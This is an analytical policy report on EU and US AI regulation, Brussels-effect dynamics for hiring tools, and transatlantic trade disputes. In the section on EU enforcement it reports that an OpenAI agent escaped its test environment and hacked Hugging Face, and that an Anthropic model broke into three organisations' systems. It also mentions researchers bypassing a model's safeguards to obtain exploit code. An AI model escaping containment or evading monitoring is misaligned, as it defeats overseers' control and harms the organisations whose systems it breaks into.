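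Without new AI legislation, Democrats can still question officials about the retreat from disparate-impact enforcement and reject nominees to the EEOC. They could also try to cut off money for the litigation task force, though Trump would have to sign the spending bill too.

### Rival forecasts for 2027

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that Trump's veto will leave room only for light regulation. Trump could indeed block a strict law, and the December order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but he cannot make Democrats pass a light law. If the two sides fail to agree, state laws continue, which many Democrats would prefer to a weak federal law that overrides them. Companies that want pre-emption may therefore have to offer more than Londoño expects.

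*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive but that a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe are possible. The prediction about state laws is well supported, since even the FRONTIER Act would leave state rules on hiring, lending and housing alone. Tougher oversight is also likely, because congressional committees can investigate without the president's consent. Closer ties to Europe are less certain while Trump controls trade policy and diplomacy.

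Hashim is the most optimistic about legislation. He expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption, to pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it after such a heavy defeat, especially as AI companies soften their opposition to regulation. The Senate arithmetic makes this possible, but the timetable is very fast given that Congress has failed to agree on pre-emption since 2025, and Hashim is guessing how Trump would react.

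Hashim's forecast is mainly about testing and approving the most powerful models and does not cover hiring or credit. A federal law of this kind is plausible by the end of 2027, but one on high-risk uses is much less likely, because it would need Republican votes and Trump's signature for the kind of anti-bias duties that his Justice Department calls unconstitutional. If he signed only a bill on the most powerful models, the American vendor would still have no federal duty to test its CV-ranking tool when the EU's rules start in December 2027.

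## Rules for the most capable models in the EU and the US

The EU and three large American states now place similar duties on companies that train the most powerful AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on such models since September 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that together these laws bring American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act. However, the laws resemble the Act's rules for general-purpose models, not its separate rules for hiring or credit. The US federal government instead asks for early access to new models, and for nearly three weeks in June 2026 it kept two of them off the market.

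### What the EU requires of model developers

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to the firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

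The developer of such a model must test it, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in Fortune (2026), includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

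A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, which sets out how dangerous a model's abilities can become before the company adds safeguards or withholds the model. They also send the AI Office a report on each model they release. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

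The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect these powers, so the EU is already enforcing its rules for the largest models, 16 months before its rules for hiring tools are due to start.

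### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act adds faster incident reports and an office to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other American state requires. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, with shared definitions and core duties.

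| Subject | EU rules for models with systemic risk | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue | 10²⁶ operations; main duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office under the Code; public summary only where needed to deal with a risk | Published by the developer |
| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; two to fifteen days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; 72 hours in New York |
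| Outside checks | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test a model | Yearly independent audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million for a first violation in New York and $3 million for later ones |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | California in January 2026, New York and Illinois in January 2027 |

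A company that met the EU's requirements would already have a written framework, test results and a procedure for reporting incidents, which would cover much of what the American rules require. The states rely more on public scrutiny, since anyone can read the framework a company publishes under California's law, while the EU relies more on officials with access to the full version.

Fines can be much larger in the EU than in New York. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of $600 million, while a first violation in New York could bring a fine of at most $1 million, or about half an hour of the company's revenue.

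The laws also define incidents differently. California's definition covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model hacked another company without hurting anyone, that might not count as an incident in California. The EU's Code does count a serious cybersecurity breach, and it requires the developer to report it within five days.

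The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds "striking" similarities between the AI Act and the June draft in Congress that builds on the state laws. It concludes that the American side is stricter, because the draft requires an outside assessor where the EU accepts a manufacturer's own declaration of conformity. But this compares the draft's rules for frontier models with the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The EU requires that declaration from the maker of a CV-ranking tool, but not for a frontier model. When only the rules for models are compared, the EU has the lower threshold and much larger fines, while Illinois has the firmer audit requirement.

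### The EU's first enforcement test

In August 2026 the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

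The AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that the companies had disclosed in July. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies had told the Commission before the news became public, according to Euronext. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

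In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk notes. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

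The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. That argument would be easier to make about a model already on sale in the EU. The timing may also be disputed, because the duties applied in July but the power to fine did not. California's law is clearer about internal use, since it requires large developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from using models inside the company.

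The Commission's capacity is also in doubt. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the advocacy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to let officials verify what developers report about their computation and test results. For now, officials rely largely on developers' own statements to judge whether they meet the most demanding duties, as they will with vendors of hiring tools.

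### Federal access to new models

The federal government is mainly concerned with hacking when it comes to frontier models. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump told security agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

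The arrangement is formally voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

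According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, the order kept users from abilities they could easily find elsewhere.

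Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order's legal basis was weak. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Fable 5 users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic "released" the technology to them. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. But the same rules exclude compiled software, even though a determined rival can take that apart too. The department also cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but its order covered foreigners from every country.

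The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing, among other things, that the models' outputs were protected information. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the courts little to decide.

### Whether the United States now licenses models

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, a Lawfare article published in October, that these steps amount to licensing, and makes the case at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had no legal duty to delay a broad launch, but it had seen the order against its competitor Anthropic two weeks earlier. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration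 had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

Critics with different politics have made related arguments. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout praised the June order for not requiring a "federal permission slip" for every model, but warned that voluntary review could become a barrier that favours established companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic the worst version of licensing because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold.

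"Licensing" describes OpenAI's experience fairly well, though not the law. Under a real licensing system, a company can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The administration finalised its framework for frontier models in August but has not published it, and in November it was still refusing to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The evidence that this is a system consists of two episodes in one summer, and because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether later releases also needed approval.

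For those weeks in June, the United States controlled a frontier model more tightly than the EU ever has. The AI Act does not require approval before a developer releases a model, and the Commission has not yet recalled one. Both governments can now remove a model from the market, but the Commission's power comes from a published statute, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Conner also asks whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Office's work could become harder.

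The evidence therefore suggests that the EU and three US states are converging, especially on written safety frameworks and incident reports. There is much less evidence of convergence between the EU and the US federal government, which has gained influence over model releases without adopting comparable public duties.

### Why agreement may not extend to hiring

Like the FRONTIER Act, the state laws on frontier models address catastrophes, which a biased hiring tool does not cause. The harm from such a tool is also harder to date. When a model breaks into another company's servers, someone can identify the date and count from it to the reporting deadline. If a hiring tool has marked women down for two years, its vendor may never find a similar date unless it compares women's scores with men's.

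People also disagree more about what counts as harm. Nobody defends the hack of Hugging Face, but the Justice Department argues that requiring companies to prevent unintended bias can be unconstitutional. The EU's list of systemic risks includes threats to fundamental rights, so the Commission could in principle treat widespread discrimination by a large model as a systemic risk. The American definitions of catastrophic risk don't include an equivalent category.

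The rules for frontier models also apply to very few firms. Those firms have large safety teams, and some would prefer predictable rules to another unexpected letter. After the controls ended, Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Rules for hiring tools affect many more businesses, because they cover vendors of every size and the employers that buy from them. Business opposition helped weaken Colorado's 2024 Act.

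The political coalitions differ for similar reasons. Republicans who worry about China or cyberattacks can support tests of frontier models, but far fewer Republicans support bias audits. The main bill in Congress on frontier-model testing has sponsors from both parties.

California, Illinois and New York City also regulate AI in hiring, but all three adopted those rules before the Illinois audit law existed. This overlap suggests that the same legislators may support rules for both hiring and the most capable models, but it does not show that one kind of rule leads to the other.

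### How audits and reporting could spread

Shared methods for regulating models could still be applied to high-risk uses. From 2028, Illinois will create steady demand for independent auditors who can examine an AI system and write a report that a regulator trusts. Firms that audit frontier developers could also sell bias audits to hiring vendors. Regulators that learn to process incident reports about models could use the same staff and procedures for other systems.

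This is more likely in the EU, where the AI Office will supervise both frontier models and many of the hiring tools that large AI companies build on them. A vendor that builds its CV-ranking tool on another developer's language model should also benefit, because that developer must tell it what the model can and cannot do. If the developer has already found that its model rates women's CVs lower, the vendor can start from that finding.

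The skills overlap only partly, though. Testing whether a model can break into a power company's network requires security experts, while comparing the shortlisting rates of men and women depends more on good data about applicants. The federal government's tests are also classified, so other auditors can't learn from them.

Low demand for audits is the larger obstacle. Frontier developers will buy audits because Illinois requires them, but the Colorado employer has no such duty, and few employers in New York City have published the audits that the city requires.

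## Whether companies will follow one standard in both markets

The vendor may give its Colorado customer the same version of the CV-ranking tool that it tests for Germany, because keeping two versions costs money, though no American law will require it to. If enough companies do this, American applicants will get some of the EU's safeguards without American legislation requiring them.

### The Brussels effect

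In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can spread its rules abroad without treaties or other countries' cooperation. She calls it the de facto effect when companies apply EU rules to everything they sell, and the de jure effect when other governments copy the rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because a company that already follows EU rules in its home market may want its government to impose them on local competitors.

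An American vendor that sells a hiring tool in Germany must follow the AI Act there. The Brussels effect occurs only if the vendor also applies the Act's rules when it sells to a customer in Denver.

Data protection is the usual precedent. A 2019 Princeton thesis found that 58 per cent of popular websites gave American users two rights from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, to erase their data and to move it elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites this figure and asks whether the AI Act would spread in the same way. The paper is based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, so some details have changed, but its account of how companies decide whether to follow one standard still holds.

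### Bradford's five conditions

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) lists five conditions. A government needs a large market, the capacity to regulate it and the political will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to what she calls an inelastic target, something that can't easily move elsewhere. Companies must also find it impractical to make different versions of their products for different markets.

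The EU meets the first condition fairly well. It has about 450 million consumers, and Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of worldwide AI spending at 5 to 20 per cent. A market that size is enough to keep most large American vendors in Europe, though most of their sales will be elsewhere. American companies also have a strong position to protect, since US-developed chatbots get more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), an article from a think tank critical of the Act.

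Regulatory capacity is currently the weakest condition, because most of the standards are late and several countries were slow to name their authorities. A vendor that expects no inspection in Germany has little reason to follow EU rules there, let alone in Colorado.

The EU's rules for hiring tools are still strict by American standards, even after the 2026 amendment. But strict rules encourage companies to follow one standard only if a single product can satisfy both legal systems. Siegmann and Anderljung assumed for simplicity that a product meeting EU rules would meet everyone else's. That assumption is now less safe because the US Justice Department might treat a bias correction made for the German market as discrimination.

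Job applicants in Munich are an inelastic target, since an employer hiring them can't avoid the Act by running the software in Ohio. But the employer can go back to reading CVs, or use a simple filter that falls outside the Act's definition of AI. So if compliance made ranking tools much more expensive, European sales could shrink and some vendors might leave the market.

The last condition explains most of the variation between products. Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons why a company might be unable to operate differently in different markets. For example, two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Software is often easier to vary by market. When European rules changed, Tesla used an update to limit its Autopilot system in Europe but not elsewhere.

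Whether AI companies will follow one standard in both markets depends a lot on how early in development the two versions would have to separate. A company can add a notice telling people they are talking to a chatbot late in development and show it only to Europeans. If it has to collect different data and retrain its model, the versions separate early, and the company has to maintain two models to offer both.

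Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expect different effects in different sectors. They expect a strong effect for medical devices, because manufacturers tend to sell one device worldwide and a separate version could mean repeating expensive studies. They expect little effect for credit scoring, because the companies that do it are mostly national or regional and follow local rules. They are unsure about hiring tools. Bad publicity about biased software pushes vendors towards the stricter standard, but the signs of a good employee may differ between countries, which gives vendors a reason to train separate models anyway.

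### One version or two

Once a vendor has decided to stay in Europe and has paid to make its tool comply there, it keeps one version if a second would cost more than applying EU rules to its sales elsewhere.

Suppose a vendor has 300 American customers, and monitoring and support to EU standards would cost an extra €400 a year for each, or €120,000 in total. The vendor would also lose €30,000 a year in profit from Americans who prefer a cheaper rival, bringing the total to €150,000. A separate American version, with its own training, testing and updates, would cost €200,000 a year, so the vendor would save €50,000 a year by selling the EU version everywhere.

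If the vendor instead trains a separate model for each employer on that employer's own hiring records, there is no large shared model to duplicate. An American version then mostly means leaving out some steps, and it costs only €90,000. With the other figures unchanged, the vendor saves €60,000 a year by keeping two versions. All these figures are invented.

| Yearly cost | One shared model | A model for each employer |
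|---|---|---|
| EU rules for 300 American customers | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Lost American profit | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Total for one version | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Cost of a second version | €200,000 | €90,000 |
| Cheaper choice | One version | Two versions |

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* says that a developer building many CV-screening models for different jobs and regions would quite likely follow the EU's rules only for its EU models. By contrast, LinkedIn would find it hard to limit a change to Europe, because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users.

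Some products fall between the two. A multinational employer may want the same staff-management software in Chicago and Frankfurt, and its vendor could either comply with EU rules everywhere or charge more for use in the EU. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* is more confident that companies will keep one product. It argues that launch delays are the main reason to split, and a weak one. This seems too confident for tools like the CV ranker, where the cost of extra work for each customer could matter more than the launch date.

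Lawsuits could also affect the choice. If tests for the German market showed that the tool marked women down, an American plaintiff could ask why the vendor left the same fault in the Colorado version. The vendor might correct both versions. Siegmann and Anderljung speculate that it might instead separate its products and teams, so that a fault found in one is weaker evidence of a fault in the other. For a vendor that has followed the Workday case, correcting both looks safer.

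### Duties that travel and duties that stay

A vendor that sells one version of its tool in both markets would still follow only some of the EU duties in the United States. Documentation is the easiest to share. Once the vendor has written down what the tool is for, how accurate it is and where it fails, it can give the same document to an American employer with little extra work. Logging is similar, because the code that records events is already in the product. Changes to the shared model that improve security or accuracy also reach every customer.

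The vendor can use only part of its data governance in both markets. It can look for gaps and bias with the same methods everywhere, but the Act requires data that suit the place where the system will operate. A model trained mostly on American careers might misjudge a German applicant who qualified through an apprenticeship. If the vendor needs German data for Germany, it may end up with two models even if it would have preferred one.

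Companies may apply the EU's risk management requirements in both markets or only in the EU. Setting up a quality management system is largely a one-off cost, although the Commission's supporting study estimated that maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year. A company that has paid for one has some reason to use it for every product. But staff who review results or watch for problems cost more as the number of customers grows, and Brookings expects many companies to save money by not doing this work outside the EU.

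Other duties stay in Europe because they depend on European institutions or on the employer. Nobody in Colorado would register the tool in the EU database or report its faults to a German authority. An American university that bought it would not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment, and American applicants would get the notices their own state requires.

### Technical standards as a second route

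Companies could also become more alike by following the same technical standard. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how to assess risks and how to review the results. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it, and the certificate means the same thing in both markets.

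Bowen and Lölfing find that many of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 correspond to the AI Act's quality management duties, and that NIST's four functions match EU requirements on risk management, data, documentation and monitoring reasonably well. NIST has also published a "crosswalk" comparing its framework with ISO/IEC 42001. If the vendor has compared men's and women's shortlisting rates for NIST's "measure" function, it can put the results in its EU file.

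The legal effects are much less alike.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standards for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation handles AI risk | How an organisation manages AI | High-risk systems and their providers' procedures |
| Outside certificate | None from NIST | Available for the organisation | Not required for hiring tools |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The organisation | The organisation | The provider, within limits set by the Act |
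| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity once the Official Journal lists the standard |

The gap is widest on fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, including harm to people's rights. ISO/IEC 42001 also asks companies to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, but the vendor could record that women score lower, decide to accept this, and keep its certificate as long as it followed its own procedures. CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate quality management standard for the Act instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

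A European standard may not protect rights well either. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) summarises Almada and Radu's argument that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with methods from product safety law, which are too limited for the purpose. If other countries copied the Act, they would copy that weakness too. In hiring, for example, a tester can measure the gap between men's and women's scores, but whether the gap is justified depends on the job and on discrimination law.

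EU product rules have often shaped international standards. Brookings points out that European standards bodies also work closely with international ones, which gives American companies a way to influence the European texts. Some convergence could therefore come from the EU adopting methods that American companies helped to write. Bowen and Lölfing warn that, for now, companies frequently need two sets of documents, tests and quality procedures.

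### What companies have done so far

The largest survey, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), examined what 2,972 companies disclose about AI. Only 13 per cent publicly claim to follow a formal governance framework, and 53 per cent of those cite the AI Act (Digital Watch, *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*). Of the companies citing the Act, 47 per cent have their headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). The foundation describes this Brussels effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

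By these percentages, roughly 205 companies cite the Act. About 96 of them, or around 3 per cent of the sample, are from outside the EU, including about 34 American companies. The share is higher where European sales matter more, and one in five American information technology companies in the survey mentions the Act.

Hajdari writes that the companies based outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but an American company that sells a high-risk system in Germany will have to comply. Many of these companies may be preparing only for their European business. To find a Brussels effect, researchers would have to ask what the companies do for customers outside the EU.

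Companies can also cite a law without following it. Only 12.4 per cent of the companies have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and 72 per cent conduct no AI impact assessments, according to Thomson Reuters. These figures come partly from public disclosures, so they may miss work that companies keep private.

In hiring, for example, Workday obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025 and had an outside firm check its programme against NIST's framework. A company-wide programme like this could serve both markets, but it is based on an international standard and an American one, not an EU one. Neither check settles the claims against Workday in the Mobley case.

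Companies can also delay a product in Europe or withhold it. Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch, a delay it blamed on the EU's digital competition law. Objections from the Irish data protection regulator delayed Meta's AI assistant, which reached the EU in March 2025. The next month, Meta released its Llama 4 models under a licence that did not allow companies based in the EU to use them directly.

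These delays weaken the idea that companies will always choose one worldwide product, although none of them involved the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article that expects the Act to have influence outside the EU, acknowledges that some companies responded to earlier EU laws with Europe-only versions of their products. Bowen and Lölfing recommend launching first in places with lighter rules when it is unclear how the law will classify a system. A hiring vendor that followed this advice would use new features on American applicants first.

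The evidence so far suggests that companies will apply only some of the EU's requirements in the United States. Documentation, logging and some testing will probably spread through large platforms and vendors that use one model for all their customers. Smaller vendors that build a separate model for each employer have less reason to repeat this costly work for their American models. No one can observe what companies actually do until the EU's high-risk rules start in December 2027.

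### Governments that copied the Act and governments that did not

South Korea has come closer to the EU's approach than any other large economy. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, including systems used in hiring and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, far below the EU's. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024. Canada's government proposed rules for high-impact systems in 2022, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

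Several other countries chose a different course. According to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, the UK prefers guidance for each sector, Japan relies on voluntary frameworks, and Switzerland plans targeted changes to existing laws. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) reports that India favours self-regulation and voluntary disclosure.

Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that the Brussels effect is weaker for AI, partly because many countries now want their own models, companies and control over data. He adds that the United States and China are competing through subsidies and export controls, while the EU finds it harder to agree on a single industrial policy. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects to the EU's influence in principle, because rules can spread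 through market access without any democratic say for the people they affect. That is a fair objection to pressure on governments, but a weaker one when a vendor freely decides to sell a better-tested product.

Crum proposes "experimentalist governance" as an alternative to the Brussels effect. On this view, governments facing an uncertain technology watch each other's results and copy selectively, and the EU learns from others as well. He also doubts that AI will be as concentrated in a few large companies as the internet economy is. Less concentration would make it harder for a handful of firms to spread EU rules around the world.

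The American record fits Crum's account better than Bradford's. Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU-style rules were unlikely at the federal level but plausible in some states. Colorado's law supported their prediction until 2026, when the state dropped the assessments but kept the distinction between developers and deployers. Technology companies had pushed for weaker rules instead of asking for EU rules at home, though they did not yet have to meet the EU's high-risk duties.

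## Trade pressure and diplomacy between Washington and Brussels

Between 2021 and 2024, American and European officials largely agreed on a common vocabulary for AI risk. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules and threatened tariffs if it doesn't. Most of that pressure has concerned online platforms and digital taxes, not hiring tools or other high-risk uses of AI.

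### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021 so that ministers could settle trade disputes early and coordinate on new technology. In December 2022 the council published a joint roadmap on AI risk management. The two sides aimed to agree on terminology, cooperate on international standards and measurement tools, and track AI risks together.

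Officials made the most progress on shared terms, publishing definitions of 65 in May 2023 and a longer list in April 2024. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool can therefore use the same definitions with customers in Germany and Colorado, but the list sets no limits on bias. Economists from the two governments also published a joint study of AI and work that includes a case study of hiring.

The most lasting agreement came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and most EU members, which revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The EU adopted nearly the same wording in its AI Act, as did Colorado in its 2024 Act. California's law on frontier models uses similar language. Colorado's 2026 law, however, no longer depends on the definition.

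The Council's ministers last met in April 2024, in Leuven, Belgium, and the Trump administration did not continue the meetings. The two sides never agreed to accept each other's tests or certificates, which would have saved the vendor more money than a shared glossary. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, counts the Council as a failure. That judgement is fair on trade but harsh on the AI work, which was modest from the start.

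### Objections to the AI Act itself

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. His specific complaints were about the EU's laws on online content and data protection. Two months later the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. This was the clearest American intervention against the AI Act, but the Code went ahead, and most of the leading American developers signed it.

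The two sides reached a trade deal in July 2025 and set out its terms in a joint statement on 21 August. The United States capped its tariff on most EU goods at 15 per cent. The EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods and said it intended to buy large amounts of American energy. It also committed to buying $40 billion of American chips. *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (Chhangani and Kumar, 2025) connects this commitment to Trump's repeal of a Biden-era rule that had restricted chip exports to parts of Europe.

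The statement does not mention the AI Act. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU made only one specific concession under that heading, a promise not to charge large internet companies fees for using its telecoms networks. The EU went further on other subjects, promising, for example, to try to keep its corporate sustainability rules from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. American negotiators got no written promise about high-risk AI, though they could evidently get one about a European law when they pushed for it.

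### Threats over other digital laws

The Trump administration has fought hardest against two other EU laws, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DMA restricts how the largest platforms can favour their own services, and the DSA requires platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. Both apply mainly to American companies, because those companies run most of the largest platforms.

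In December 2025 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" against what it considered unfair treatment of American technology firms (Fortune, 2025). It suggested fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists firms the office named, including the delivery company DHL, the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral. Mistral was an odd target because its chief executive had asked the EU that summer to pause the AI Act. ITIF quotes the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that by April 2026 the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever".

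A week after the trade threat, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Breton had overseen the drafting of the AI Act, but American officials cited the DSA and pressure on platforms to remove speech. One of the five already lived in the United States, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. The EU did not repeal or suspend the DSA in response.

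The threats continued in 2026. In June, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. In July, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the DMA and DSA under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the government impose tariffs after finding that another country's practices unfairly burden American commerce. It became more important to Trump after the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs he had announced in 2025.

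Trump promised such an investigation on 24 July, a day after the EU fined Google €890 million for favouring its own search engine and app store. *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026) reports that Trump expected the fines to be "entirely" reversed. Hours before he made the promise, his administration had imposed new tariffs on many countries, this time over imports made with forced labour. The EU's rate was 10 per cent, according to *Donald Trump’s new 10 per cent tariff on EU will be ‘all-inclusive’* (The Irish Times, 2026). USTR does not appear to have published findings on the technology fines by early December.

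The EU nevertheless faces another tariff. On 25 November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had unreasonable practices that led to excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods, and the Commission objected, according to NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026). Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that companies and governments can comment until 5 January 2027. This dispute doesn't concern digital law, but the administration could still offer lower tariffs in exchange for changes to digital rules.

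Washington and Brussels are also arguing over Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains that Washington wants to turn into a wider economic security pact. Some EU countries worried that the draft was vague and could limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The pact could eventually affect the AI Act more than a tariff on cars would, because governments that sign it may find it harder to add AI rules later.

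### Whether the AI Act is unfair to American companies

Nagrath, writing for the think tank ITIF, argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act because they supply so much of Europe's AI. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. American companies also sell many high-risk systems in Europe, such as Palantir's software for police forces in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Nagrath expects Chinese firms, which sell much less there, to save on compliance and use the money to catch up with the United States.

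The EU replies that the Act applies to every company that sells in its market, wherever the company is based, and that Europe has the right to set its own rules. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* quotes a speech in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said, "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations."

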